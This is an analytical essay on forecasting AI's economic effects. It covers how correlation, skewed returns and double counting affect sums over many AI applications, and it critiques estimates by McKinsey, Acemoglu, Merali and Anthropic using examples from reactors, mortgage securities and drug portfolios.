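The table shows what happens when the same potential gain of 10 per cent of GDP is spread over different numbers of applications. Each application has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain is 1 per cent of GDP in every row.

| Applications | Gain from each | Chance of any gain | Chance of a total gain of 5% or more |
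|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 34% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 98.5% | about 1 in 5 billion |

Splitting the potential gain among more applications makes some gain more likely, but beyond two applications it makes a large gain less likely. The row with the 98.5 per cent chance of some gain has the lowest chance of a large one, so that figure is not evidence of a large effect.

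*Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose someone divides a fixed sum among independent bets, each with the same chance of winning, and wants the best chance of reaching a threshold. If each bet has at most an even chance and the threshold is more than half of the largest possible total, the best choice is to put everything on one bet. If the threshold is exactly half, the best choice is two equal bets, which is why the second row of the table has the highest chance of a 5 per cent gain. But if the threshold is below the expected total, spreading the money thinly enough makes success almost certain.

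In a mixed list, the largest entry can therefore determine the forecast. If 39 applications are worth 0.25 per cent of GDP each and one is worth 10 per cent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of a total gain of at least 5 per cent is almost exactly 10 per cent. Removing all 39 small applications would barely change that probability, while removing the large one would reduce it to almost nothing. The forecaster should spend most of the effort examining the evidence for the large application's size and its 10 per cent chance.

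Real innovations differ greatly in value. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10 per cent of each sample captured between 48 and 93 per cent of its total returns. The study measured financial returns rather than effects on GDP, but such skewed results make a list of forty equally valuable applications look unrealistic.

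This finding supports the best defence of long lists. Nobody can reliably identify the rare huge success in advance, so a longer list is more likely to include it. Scherer and Harhoff argue that a technology programme must often support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. But they also find the outcomes so skewed that even a large number of projects leaves substantial uncertainty about the total.

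The size of that uncertainty depends on how rare the huge successes are. Suppose each of forty applications has a 1 per cent chance of raising GDP by 10 per cent by itself. The chance that at least one does so is 33 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure falls to 4 per cent. A longer list raises this chance because any application on it could be the huge success, but the forecast now depends on a very small probability that is hard to estimate.

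### If 10 per cent is wrong

The next table repeats the calculations with chances of 5 and 20 per cent for each application. The last two rows compare the forty applications worth 0.25 per cent of GDP each with the single one worth 10 per cent.

| Result | 5% chance each | 10% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes out of 40 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| At least 1 success | 87% | 98.5% | 99.99% |
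| At least 5 successes | 5% | 37% | 92% |
| At least 10 successes | 0.002% | 0.5% | 27% |
| Gain of 5% of GDP or more, forty small applications | practically zero | about 1 in 5 billion | 0.002% |
| Gain of 5% of GDP or more, one large application | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The chance of at least one success is high in every column, but the chance of ten or more is about 13,000 times as high in the last column as in the first. Forecasters could easily disagree about whether an untested application has a 5 or a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. They would still agree that at least one application will probably succeed, but only the more optimistic forecaster would take the possibility of ten successes seriously. An optimist can fairly say that a 27 per cent chance of ten or more is too high to ignore, but it is far from near-certainty.

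Even a single success becomes less certain when each application has a lower chance of succeeding. Liang and colleagues report that about 9 per cent of the deals in their data succeeded, compared with roughly 2 per cent of early-stage venture investments generally, because deals with observable outcomes tend to be the better ones. A forecaster who takes success rates from well-known AI projects could overestimate them for the same reason. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) calculated that if forty independent investments each have a 2 per cent chance of exceptional success, there is about a 45 per cent chance that none achieves it. That falls to about 20 per cent if each investment has a 4 per cent chance, and to about 4 per cent if each has an 8 per cent chance.

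### What the argument does establish

If the probabilities are right and the applications are independent, at least one application will almost certainly have a notable effect. Even one that adds 0.25 per cent to a GDP of $20 trillion is worth $50 billion a year, and a government might reasonably prepare for such gains without knowing which application will produce them.

The applications on the same list cannot produce a change on the scale that economists call transformative. That would mean tripling productivity growth from 1 to 3 per cent a year, which would leave output about 34 per cent higher after fifteen years than it would otherwise have been. Even if all forty small applications succeeded, together they would add only 10 per cent.

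The formula for at least one success can support a forecast of transformation if each entry would transform society by itself, as with Karnofsky's possible paths to AI with effects on the largest scale. If forty independent paths each had a 10 per cent chance, transformation would be 98.5 per cent likely. But giving an application a 10 per cent chance of transforming society is a far bolder claim than giving it a 10 per cent chance of becoming a useful product, and the forecaster would have to defend the bolder claim for each of the forty.

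## Applications that succeed or fail together

If forty applications each have a 10 per cent chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.5 per cent. If a common cause affects them, the same estimates can lead to very different forecasts.

### One shared condition

Suppose all forty applications depend on one condition, such as language models becoming reliable enough to work without supervision. The condition has a 20 per cent chance of holding by the forecast date. If it holds, each application has a 42 per cent chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 2 per cent chance. In either state, the applications then succeed or fail independently of one another. The average chance for each one is still 10 per cent:

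0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10

A forecaster who examined the applications one at a time would see no difference between this case and the independent one. The chance that all forty fail is quite different:

0.2 × 0.58⁴⁰ + 0.8 × 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of successes | Independent applications | One shared condition |
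|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 98.5% | 64% |
| At least 2 | 92% | 35% |
| At least 5 | 37% | 20% |
| At least 7 | 10% | 20% |
| At least 10 | 0.5% | 20% |

The expected number of successes is four in both columns. But with the shared condition, the probability of exactly four successes is about 0.6 per cent, compared with 21 per cent without it. This is because the average is almost seventeen successes if the condition holds and less than one if it fails.

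A common cause of this kind makes very large change more likely, but it also makes it less certain that there will be any change at all. In this example, it lowers the chance of reaching any target up to six successes and raises the chance of reaching any target of seven or more. The effect is greatest for the highest targets. The chance of twenty successes, enough to raise GDP by 5 per cent in the earlier example, rises from about one in five billion with independent applications to about 4 per cent with the shared condition.

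Defenders of the additive argument can fairly point out that a 20 per cent chance of ten or more successes is forty times the independent figure. But they can't combine it with the 98.5 per cent chance of at least one success, because the two figures come from incompatible assumptions. Ten or more successes are not nearly certain in either column. To show that a shared condition makes them so, a forecaster would have to show that the condition is nearly certain to hold, which is the approach of forecasters who rely on a single general capability.

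### Correlation and the effective number of bets

Statisticians measure how strongly two outcomes go together by their correlation, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always match. For two applications that each succeed with probability p, the correlation r is:

r = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, two applications both succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0356. Subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 0.09 gives a correlation of 0.28. Once one application has succeeded, the chance that any other will succeed rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, because the first success is strong evidence that the shared condition holds.

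The correlation also determines how widely the number of successes varies. Each of the n applications contributes its own variance of p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further r × p(1 − p). The total is:

Variance = n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For forty independent applications, the variance is 3.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.9 successes. With a correlation of 0.28, the variance is 43.5 and the standard deviation is about 6.6.

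The last factor in the formula gives a convenient summary. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of independent bets, meaning the number of independent applications whose success rate would be as hard to predict as the success rate of the whole list:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The forty applications are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. Adding sixty more with the same correlation, r, raises this effective number to 3.4, and it can never exceed 1/r, or about 3.5, however many are added.

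The effective number describes the spread of outcomes, so forecasters shouldn't use it in the formula for the probability of at least one success. Doing so would give 29 per cent instead of the correct 64 per cent. Most of the difference arises because each application still has a 2 per cent chance of success when the condition fails. Over forty attempts, that makes at least one success more likely than not.

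The chance of at least one success can differ even when the average chance of success and the correlation are the same. Suppose the shared condition has a 28.1 per cent chance of holding, each application has a 35.6 per cent chance of succeeding if it holds, and none can succeed if it doesn't. The average is still 10 per cent and the correlation 0.28, but the chance of at least one success is only 28 per cent, and the chance of ten or more is 27 per cent. Lengthening the list to a hundred applications would leave the chance of at least one success at 28 per cent, but would raise it to 89 per cent in the original example. A forecaster therefore has to say which applications could still succeed if the shared condition failed.

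### Reactors, mortgages and drugs

Engineers met this problem when they calculated the benefit of backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or the same maintenance error. The chance that both fail is then about 0.06 per cent, six times as high. Adding a third pump would lower the chance of total failure only to about 0.05 per cent, because the shared cause would disable that pump too.

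These figures are illustrative, but engineers regularly make such allowances. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of such failures, and its *CCF Parameter Estimations 2010* (2012) derives figures from that database for analysts to use. Forecasters of AI applications have no comparable record to draw on when they choose a correlation.

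Banks made the same kind of calculation with loans before the financial crisis of 2008, and many of their results were badly wrong. They pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The senior tranche loses money only after the junior tranche has lost everything. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain why correlation matters with an example of two bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of default. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default, which has a probability of 1 per cent if the defaults are independent but 10 per cent if the bonds always default together.

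The junior claim, by contrast, becomes safer when defaults are correlated. It fails if either bond defaults, so its risk is 19 per cent when the defaults are independent and 10 per cent when they coincide. The senior claim resembles a bet on at least one success, and the junior claim resembles a bet that everything succeeds. As with the forty applications, correlation makes the first bet riskier and the second safer.

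Coval and colleagues also simulated forty pools of a hundred bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of default, and the correlation within each pool was 0.20. The senior tranche of a pool was rated AAA, the top rating. When they raised the correlation to 0.80, its rating fell below investment grade, although its expected payoff remained fairly secure. Securities built by pooling the middle tranches were much more fragile. One dropped from AAA to a B grade when the correlation rose to 0.40.

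Real mortgage securities had this structure. Many contained subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and the mortgages in a pool often came from similar places and years. When house prices fell, many borrowers defaulted together. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of the tranches it had rated in pools of asset-backed securities, and 14 per cent of those initially rated AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA-rated securities during the wider crisis.

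Underestimated correlation was one of several causes. Individual borrowers also defaulted more often than expected, and lenders recovered less from those who did. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that "ratings shopping", in which issuers seek the agency that will give the best rating, may have contributed. The episode is still a fair warning for the additive argument. The analysts had data on past defaults and incentives to study it, yet their calculation relied on many risks being separate and failed when those risks turned out to be linked.

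The closest precedent for a list of applications is a portfolio of experimental drugs. In *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, the economist Lo (2021) imagines a fund that invests $200 million in each of 150 cancer drug programmes. Each programme has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a successful drug would be worth $12.3 billion in the tenth year. If the programmes are independent, the probability that at least three succeed is 98.18 per cent. The fund could therefore borrow against the value of three successful drugs with about the same risk of default as a sound company.

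Lo then drops the assumption of independence. The right-hand column of the table shows the effective number of bets, calculated from his figures.

| Correlation between programmes | Chance of at least 3 successes | Effective number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 89.3% | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 56.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 22.9% | 1.2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which might be hard to notice between any two programmes, raises the risk of missing the target of three successes from under 2 per cent to almost 11 per cent. The fund expects 7.5 successes on average, and correlation makes a target well below that average harder to reach.

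The strength of the correlation depends partly on which programmes the investor chooses. Lo notes that drug companies tend to pursue the same promising ideas, and that when one drug fails in a trial, the prospects of others that work the same way usually worsen. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) finds that drug programmes increasingly cluster on the same biological targets and that their approval outcomes have become more correlated. Rare diseases are an exception, because their causes are so varied that Lo considers it a reasonable approximation to treat the programmes' outcomes as independent. He thinks ten or twenty such programmes could be enough for an attractive fund.

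Lo and Siah find in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects* that correlation makes such a fund less attractive, but that its risk and return remain promising when the correlation is moderate. No one has yet launched a pure fund of this kind. Cho and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the lack of widely accepted ways to measure the risk, including models of the probability of default.

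### What AI applications have in common

The same few language models could underlie many AI applications, even ones as different as reading scans and drafting contracts. A defender of the additive argument might reply that several companies build such models independently, so when one model fails at a task, another will probably succeed. Researchers have tested this by comparing the models' mistakes.

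*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, which covered 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

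Models from the same company, or with similar designs and sizes, agreed on more of their errors. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. If that pattern continues, buying from several leading developers will give less protection against shared errors as their models improve, although the better models will make fewer errors in total.

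A hiring simulation in the same study directly tests the formula for at least one success. Each of twenty firms interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, because 0.75 to the twentieth power is about 0.003. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap is probably legitimate, since twenty good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But the simulation shows how far a formula that assumes independence can mislead when every decision uses the same evidence and similar methods.

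Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from competing companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

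More recent work also finds that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among the fifteen was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

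That last figure gives the additive argument limited support. Even when errors are strongly correlated, it can be very likely that at least one of many attempts succeeds. But that success is useful only if someone can identify it, which a majority vote could not do. This is less of a problem for a list of applications than for a panel of models, because customers and clinical trials can often identify a successful application afterward.

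These studies show that competing models share weaknesses, but none measures how closely the success of one application is correlated with the success of another. A model that answers a legal question wrongly might still be good enough for a profitable product, and two products can fail for unrelated commercial reasons. The studies therefore don't justify using 0.6 or 0.77 in the formula for the effective number of bets.

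Another likely common cause is capital, and the evidence again comes from drug development. Lo finds that the shares of small biotechnology companies almost always respond more strongly to the stock market than the average share does, while those of large drug companies respond less. He explains this by the small companies' need for outside money. The market has no effect on whether a molecule works, but a small company that can't raise funds in a downturn has to stop its research, however promising the science.

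Lo offers Moderna as an exception that supports his explanation. The company had raised billions of dollars, and its shares barely followed the market. But his estimate for Moderna covers December 2018 to August 2020, which includes the first months of the pandemic, when its shares may have moved because of news about its vaccine. Conter and Ion provide firmer evidence from individual drug programmes. Companies increasingly gave lack of funding as the reason for ending a programme, and did so more often when raising money from shareholders became more expensive. AI start-ups that depend on outside investors face the same risk, while large companies that pay for AI from their own profits are less exposed.

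Chips, electricity, regulation and security incidents could also affect many applications at once, but each has a different reach. A shortage of advanced chips would raise costs for nearly everyone who needs large models. A freeze on new grid connections for data centres in one region would delay projects planned there, but existing data centres would keep running and developers could build elsewhere. A stricter rule on medical devices would affect a system that reads scans but not one that drives lorries.

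A pause in training after a security incident would also affect some applications more than others. If one developer stopped training its most capable models for several weeks, products that used its existing models could keep running, and competitors could continue training unless they paused too. Applications that need a better model would be most at risk. A short delay could make them miss a deadline next year, but it would hardly change a forecast for 2040. A pause would be a common cause of failure for the whole list only if it lasted long enough, and spread to enough developers, to keep most applications from succeeding by the forecast date.

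The result depends heavily on how many applications share a cause. Suppose the forty applications fall into four groups of ten, each with its own condition. Each condition has a 20 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, and the success rates are the same as before. The chance of at least one success is then 82 per cent, between the 64 per cent for a single condition and the 98.5 per cent for independent applications. The chance of ten or more successes is about 8 per cent. A high chance of at least one success is therefore easier to defend when the applications depend on different technology, funding and regulators.

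### When multiplying makes an outcome look too unlikely

Ignoring shared causes can also make a forecast too pessimistic. A single application may have to pass several stages. If success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, multiplying the stages' probabilities as though they were independent underestimates the application's chance of success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a common form of this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

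As the blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes him, Yudkowsky describes three problems that often occur together:

- People multiply the probability of each stage as it looks today, instead of its probability if all the earlier stages have gone well.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything seem improbable.

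His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016, which he did win. Multiplying a 50 per cent chance for each stage gives a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving all six. But a candidate who has survived the first four is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50 per cent.

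*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* shows how far reluctance to use extreme numbers can distort a result. Suppose the correct probability of a claim is 90 per cent, and a sceptic splits it into 24 parts that all have to be true. If the sceptic gives each part 95 per cent, which seems generous, the combined probability is only 29 per cent. Each part would need about 99.6 per cent to reach the correct answer, and few people would volunteer a figure that high.

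Critics reply that the name makes a valid method sound like a mistake. A commenter in that discussion calls this the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" and points out that the following equation is always true:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Here "given" means that the forecaster assumes the earlier events have happened. The equation doesn't require the stages to be independent, and a forecaster who fills it in correctly will get the right answer with any number of stages. But it is hard to imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded and revise one's opinions as much as one would if they really had.

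jefftk defends the method from experience. Yudkowsky had criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that there was only one plausible route to revival, so it left out no important alternatives. The post also notes that businesses routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and claims that this works much better than guessing the total. That is a favourable case, because a business can measure each rate among the people who completed the previous step. Nobody can yet measure how often hospitals adopt a scan reader that regulators approve in 2035.

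The correction makes a large difference to the earlier example of an application with four stages and a 70 per cent chance at each, which had a 24 per cent chance of passing them all if the stages were independent. Now suppose there is an even chance that the application is strong, in which case it passes each stage with a probability of 95 per cent, and otherwise it is weak and passes each with a probability of 45 per cent. Its chance at any one stage, judged from the start, is still 70 per cent. But passing one stage is evidence that it is strong, so its chance at the next one rises:

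0.70 × 0.79 × 0.86 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43

Assuming independence would have understated the chance of success by almost half. A common cause within an application therefore raises the chance that it passes every stage, so a sceptic who multiplies the stage probabilities as if they were independent underestimates that chance. A common cause across applications lowers the chance that at least one of them succeeds, so an enthusiast who multiplies their failure probabilities in the same way overestimates it.

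The same chain works for a list of applications if each link is the failure of one application. In the example with one shared condition, the first application has a 90 per cent chance of failing. Its failure makes the shared condition less likely to hold, which raises the second application's chance of failing to 92.8 per cent. If the second also fails, the third has a 94.8 per cent chance of failing, and if the first ten all fail, the eleventh has a chance of almost 98 per cent. Multiplying all forty probabilities gives a 36 per cent chance that no application succeeds, whereas using 90 per cent for each gives 1.5 per cent.

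Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies this reasoning to an argument that lists four ways humanity could survive advanced AI. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25 per cent. Two of the four are making AI systems' goals safe and detecting systems whose goals are dangerous. People may need trustworthy AI to detect dangerous systems, so if the goals can't be made safe, detection is also more likely to fail. When Grossi allows for this link, the probability rises to about 9.4 per cent, and a further link raises it to 10.4. He gets these numbers by treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial, so they illustrate the direction of the correction better than its size.

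He also considers a forecaster who adds a line for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving that line a 50 per cent chance halves the probability of catastrophe, to about 3.1 per cent. Replacing it with four unknown ways, each with a 50 per cent chance, cuts the probability to about 0.4 per cent, although the forecaster has learned nothing about any of them. An enthusiast can do the same with a list of applications by adding lines, each with a middling probability.

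## Adding up the economic value of applications

Instead of deciding how many successes amount to transformation, a forecaster can add up what the applications would be worth in money. Large applications then count for more than small ones, and anyone can compare the total with the size of the economy. If application i would be worth vᵢ a year and succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected value of the whole list is:

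Expected total = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose forty applications each have a 10 per cent chance of success, and each would be worth $100 billion a year if it succeeded. Their expected total value is $400 billion a year, whether or not their successes depend on a common cause. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results can give the wrong total if the value of one application depends on which others succeed. Many published sums leave out the probabilities, which in this example would give a total of $4 trillion.

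### Sixty-three uses of generative AI

The best-known sum of this kind comes from the consultancy McKinsey's 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI*. It valued 63 uses of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide.

The analysts started from what companies spend on a function and estimated how much of that spending generative AI could save, or how much extra revenue it could bring in. For customer care, they put the gain at 30 to 45 per cent of the function's current cost, so a company that spends $100 million a year on it would add $30 million to $45 million to the total. About three quarters of the estimated value came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

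The world economy produced roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the 63 uses are worth between 2.6 and 4.4 per cent of that. McKinsey says its estimate would roughly double if it included generative AI built into software that people use for other tasks, which would raise the upper figure to about 9 per cent. Economists have proposed a tripling of productivity growth, from 1 to 3 per cent a year, as the lower threshold for transformative AI. After ten years, output would be about 22 per cent higher with 3 per cent growth than with 1 per cent. McKinsey's total is well below that, even if every use succeeds.

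### What became of the internet-of-things forecast

McKinsey had already published a similar sum for the internet of things, meaning sensors and machines connected to computers over a network. In 2015 it estimated that hundreds of possible uses could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion in 2025. Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, checked the firm's progress towards that figure and explained how it values each use:

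Value = scale × adoption × impact

Scale is the spending or activity that the use could affect, adoption is the fraction of potential users who put it into full operation, and impact is the improvement for those who do. Suppose factories spend $1 trillion a year on maintenance, 30 per cent of them install sensors that warn of breakdowns, and the sensors cut maintenance costs by 10 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a value of $30 billion a year. McKinsey's experts estimated adoption and impact for each use by collective judgement.

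Chui and colleagues put the value captured by the end of 2020 at $1.6 trillion, towards the lower end of the scenarios from 2015. The value would then have had to grow by about 20 per cent a year for five years to reach the bottom of the range for 2025, and by about 47 per cent a year to reach the top. McKinsey's summary of the findings, *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030*, acknowledges that the market had grown more slowly than the firm expected in 2015. The 2020 figure can't show whether the forecast for 2025 came true, and it is itself an estimate by the firm that made the forecast.

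McKinsey's new range for 2030 was $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion. The upper end was only 14 per cent higher than that of the old range for 2025, so McKinsey had in effect postponed much of the value by five years.

The errors varied by setting. People adopted connected devices at home faster than expected, while factories, where McKinsey expected the most value, lagged behind. The technology generally worked, but 70 per cent of manufacturers had been unable to expand it beyond trials. Chui and colleagues divided the potential value in 2020 into 99 combinations of a setting and a group of uses, and the top five accounted for about 52 per cent of it.

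Many of the uses also depend on interoperability, the ability of devices from different makers to work together. It is necessary for about 25 per cent of the value at the low end of the 2030 range and up to 74 per cent at the high end. Without that value, the low estimate would fall to about $4.1 trillion and the high one to about $3.3 trillion. The high estimate therefore depends largely on one shared condition, even though it adds up more than a hundred separate uses.

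Chui and colleagues list several other limits. They did not adjust the estimates for risk and included consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, which GDP leaves out. They also call the estimates "not additive" because some applications overlap, even though the headline figure is a total.

### Counting the same saving twice

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on answering customers' calls. A chatbot that handles 40 per cent of the calls would save $40 million, and so would software that prevents 40 per cent of the calls by detecting faults in the company's products early. If the company uses both, the software prevents 40 calls in every hundred and the chatbot handles 40 per cent of the remaining 60, so the company saves $64 million, not the $80 million found by adding the separate values. With a third application of the same kind, the saving would be about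 $78 million, while the separate values would add up to $120 million, more than the company spends on calls.

This error is small when few applications succeed. If the chatbot and the fault detector each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the simple sum gives an expected saving of $8 million and the correct figure is $7.84 million, a difference of about 2 per cent. If both are certain to succeed, the sum is 25 per cent too high. Double counting therefore distorts forecasts most when they require a large share of the listed applications to succeed, as most forecasts of transformation do. A common cause increases the error because it makes applications more likely to succeed together.

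Some apparent gains also come at someone else's expense. If better advertising wins a company $10 million in sales from its rivals, the company gains but the economy may not. And a total may count the same dollar three times if it includes the revenue of the firm selling an AI system, the savings of the firm buying it and the lower prices that the buyer's customers pay.

### Adding tasks instead

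Economists can avoid most double counting by starting from the work people do now. They divide the whole economy into tasks, so that the tasks' shares of GDP add up to 100 per cent, and ask how much AI would reduce the cost of each one. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 shows how to combine the answers. For tasks, it says roughly this:

Gain in total factor productivity ≈ Σ (task's share of GDP) × (cost saving in that task)

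If a task accounts for 2 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.6 per cent of GDP, because the saving frees that much labour and capital to produce something else.

The formula needs no information about how the tasks fit together. If firms have already chosen the cheapest methods available, they gain little by rearranging the other tasks when the cost of one changes slightly. This reasoning holds for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs, and becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

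Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu had circulated a draft in April 2024, in which he multiplied four numbers:

- 19.9 per cent is the share of work exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or substantially speed it up. It comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- 23 per cent is the part of that exposed work that firms could profitably automate within ten years.
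- 27 per cent is the average saving in labour costs, from early experiments with call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks.
- 57 per cent is labour's share of the cost of the exposed tasks, since a saving in labour does not reduce what firms spend on buildings and machines.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The gain in total factor productivity is thus about 0.7 per cent. Marginal Revolution's post on the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warns that this is the total over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year, and says that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55 per cent, because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks and AI will probably help less with harder ones.

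The 23 per cent is the easiest factor to challenge. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to build a costly system for one narrow job, whereas a language model can do many jobs with little adaptation. But removing this factor would raise the total only to about 3 per cent. Even if AI could profitably assist with every task in the economy, a 27 per cent saving in labour costs would yield only about a 15 per cent gain, still below the 22 per cent that corresponds to tripled growth. Under this method, AI therefore can't transform the economy by assisting with more tasks unless it also saves much more on each one.

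### A result 28 times as large

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025), the economist Ali Merali used the same method and got a far larger result. Merali first ran an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as evaluating contracts with suppliers, either without AI or with one of thirteen language models assigned at random. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and $30 for each good one.

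Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81.3 per cent. Each additional year of progress in the models was associated with an 8 per cent fall in the time taken. Merali extended that trend five years ahead, to the middle of the coming decade, and took the result as the average gain for all ten years:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751

Workers with AI would then be 175 per cent more productive on exposed tasks than workers without it. Multiplying by the exposed share of tasks and the labour share gives the total:

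0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The answer matches the first factor only because the other two happen to multiply to almost exactly one. A gain of 19.9 per cent over ten years is close to the 22 per cent threshold. The table shows where the difference from Acemoglu's draft arises.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 19.9% | 19.9% | 1 |
| Part of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
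| Gain per task found in experiments | 27% | 81.3% | 3.0 |
| Further gain from better models | none | 81.3% rises to 175.1% | 2.2 |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| Total over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | 28 |

The largest part of the gap comes from Merali's assumption that automation will be profitable wherever it is possible. Merali assumes this because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is reasonable for computing costs, but firms also have to pay to connect the model to their systems and check its work. Restoring the assumption that only 23 per cent of automatable tasks are profitable to automate would reduce the total from 19.9 to 4.6 per cent.

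The experimental gain is also less certain than it appears, because average earnings per minute give extra weight to very fast work. Suppose two people each need 30 minutes for a $15 task, and AI cuts one person's time to 10 minutes but doesn't help the other. Their average earnings per minute double, from $0.50 to $1.00, but their combined time falls only from 60 minutes to 40, so output per hour rises by 50 per cent. Hulten's theorem is based on the saving in total cost. Merali reports an average time of about 26 minutes for all participants and about 25 for those without AI. These rounded averages may cover different samples, but they are hard to reconcile with 81 per cent more output per hour across the whole group.

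AI helped much more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required several steps in other software. Base earnings rose by $0.83 a minute for the analytical tasks but by only $0.18 for the multi-step ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. As Merali notes, participants had only a simple chat window, which probably limited the gains on multi-step tasks. Current systems can operate software themselves, so the experiment may understate what they can do. The tasks in the experiment were also short, whereas many tasks exposed to AI in the wider economy belong to projects that last for days.

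The 8 per cent trend is also uncertain. Merali measured progress in months since November 2022 and assigned month zero to the group without AI. Unless the analysis accounted for that group separately, part of the trend may reflect the difference between having AI and not having it. Newer models could then be improving people's speed by less than 8 per cent a year.

### Estimates from conversations, and other newer sums

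*Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, which develops Claude, based its estimate on how people use AI in practice. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without its help. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80 per cent. Anthropic matched the conversations to occupations, weighted the savings by wages and combined them using Hulten's theorem. It concluded that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if they came into general use over ten years.

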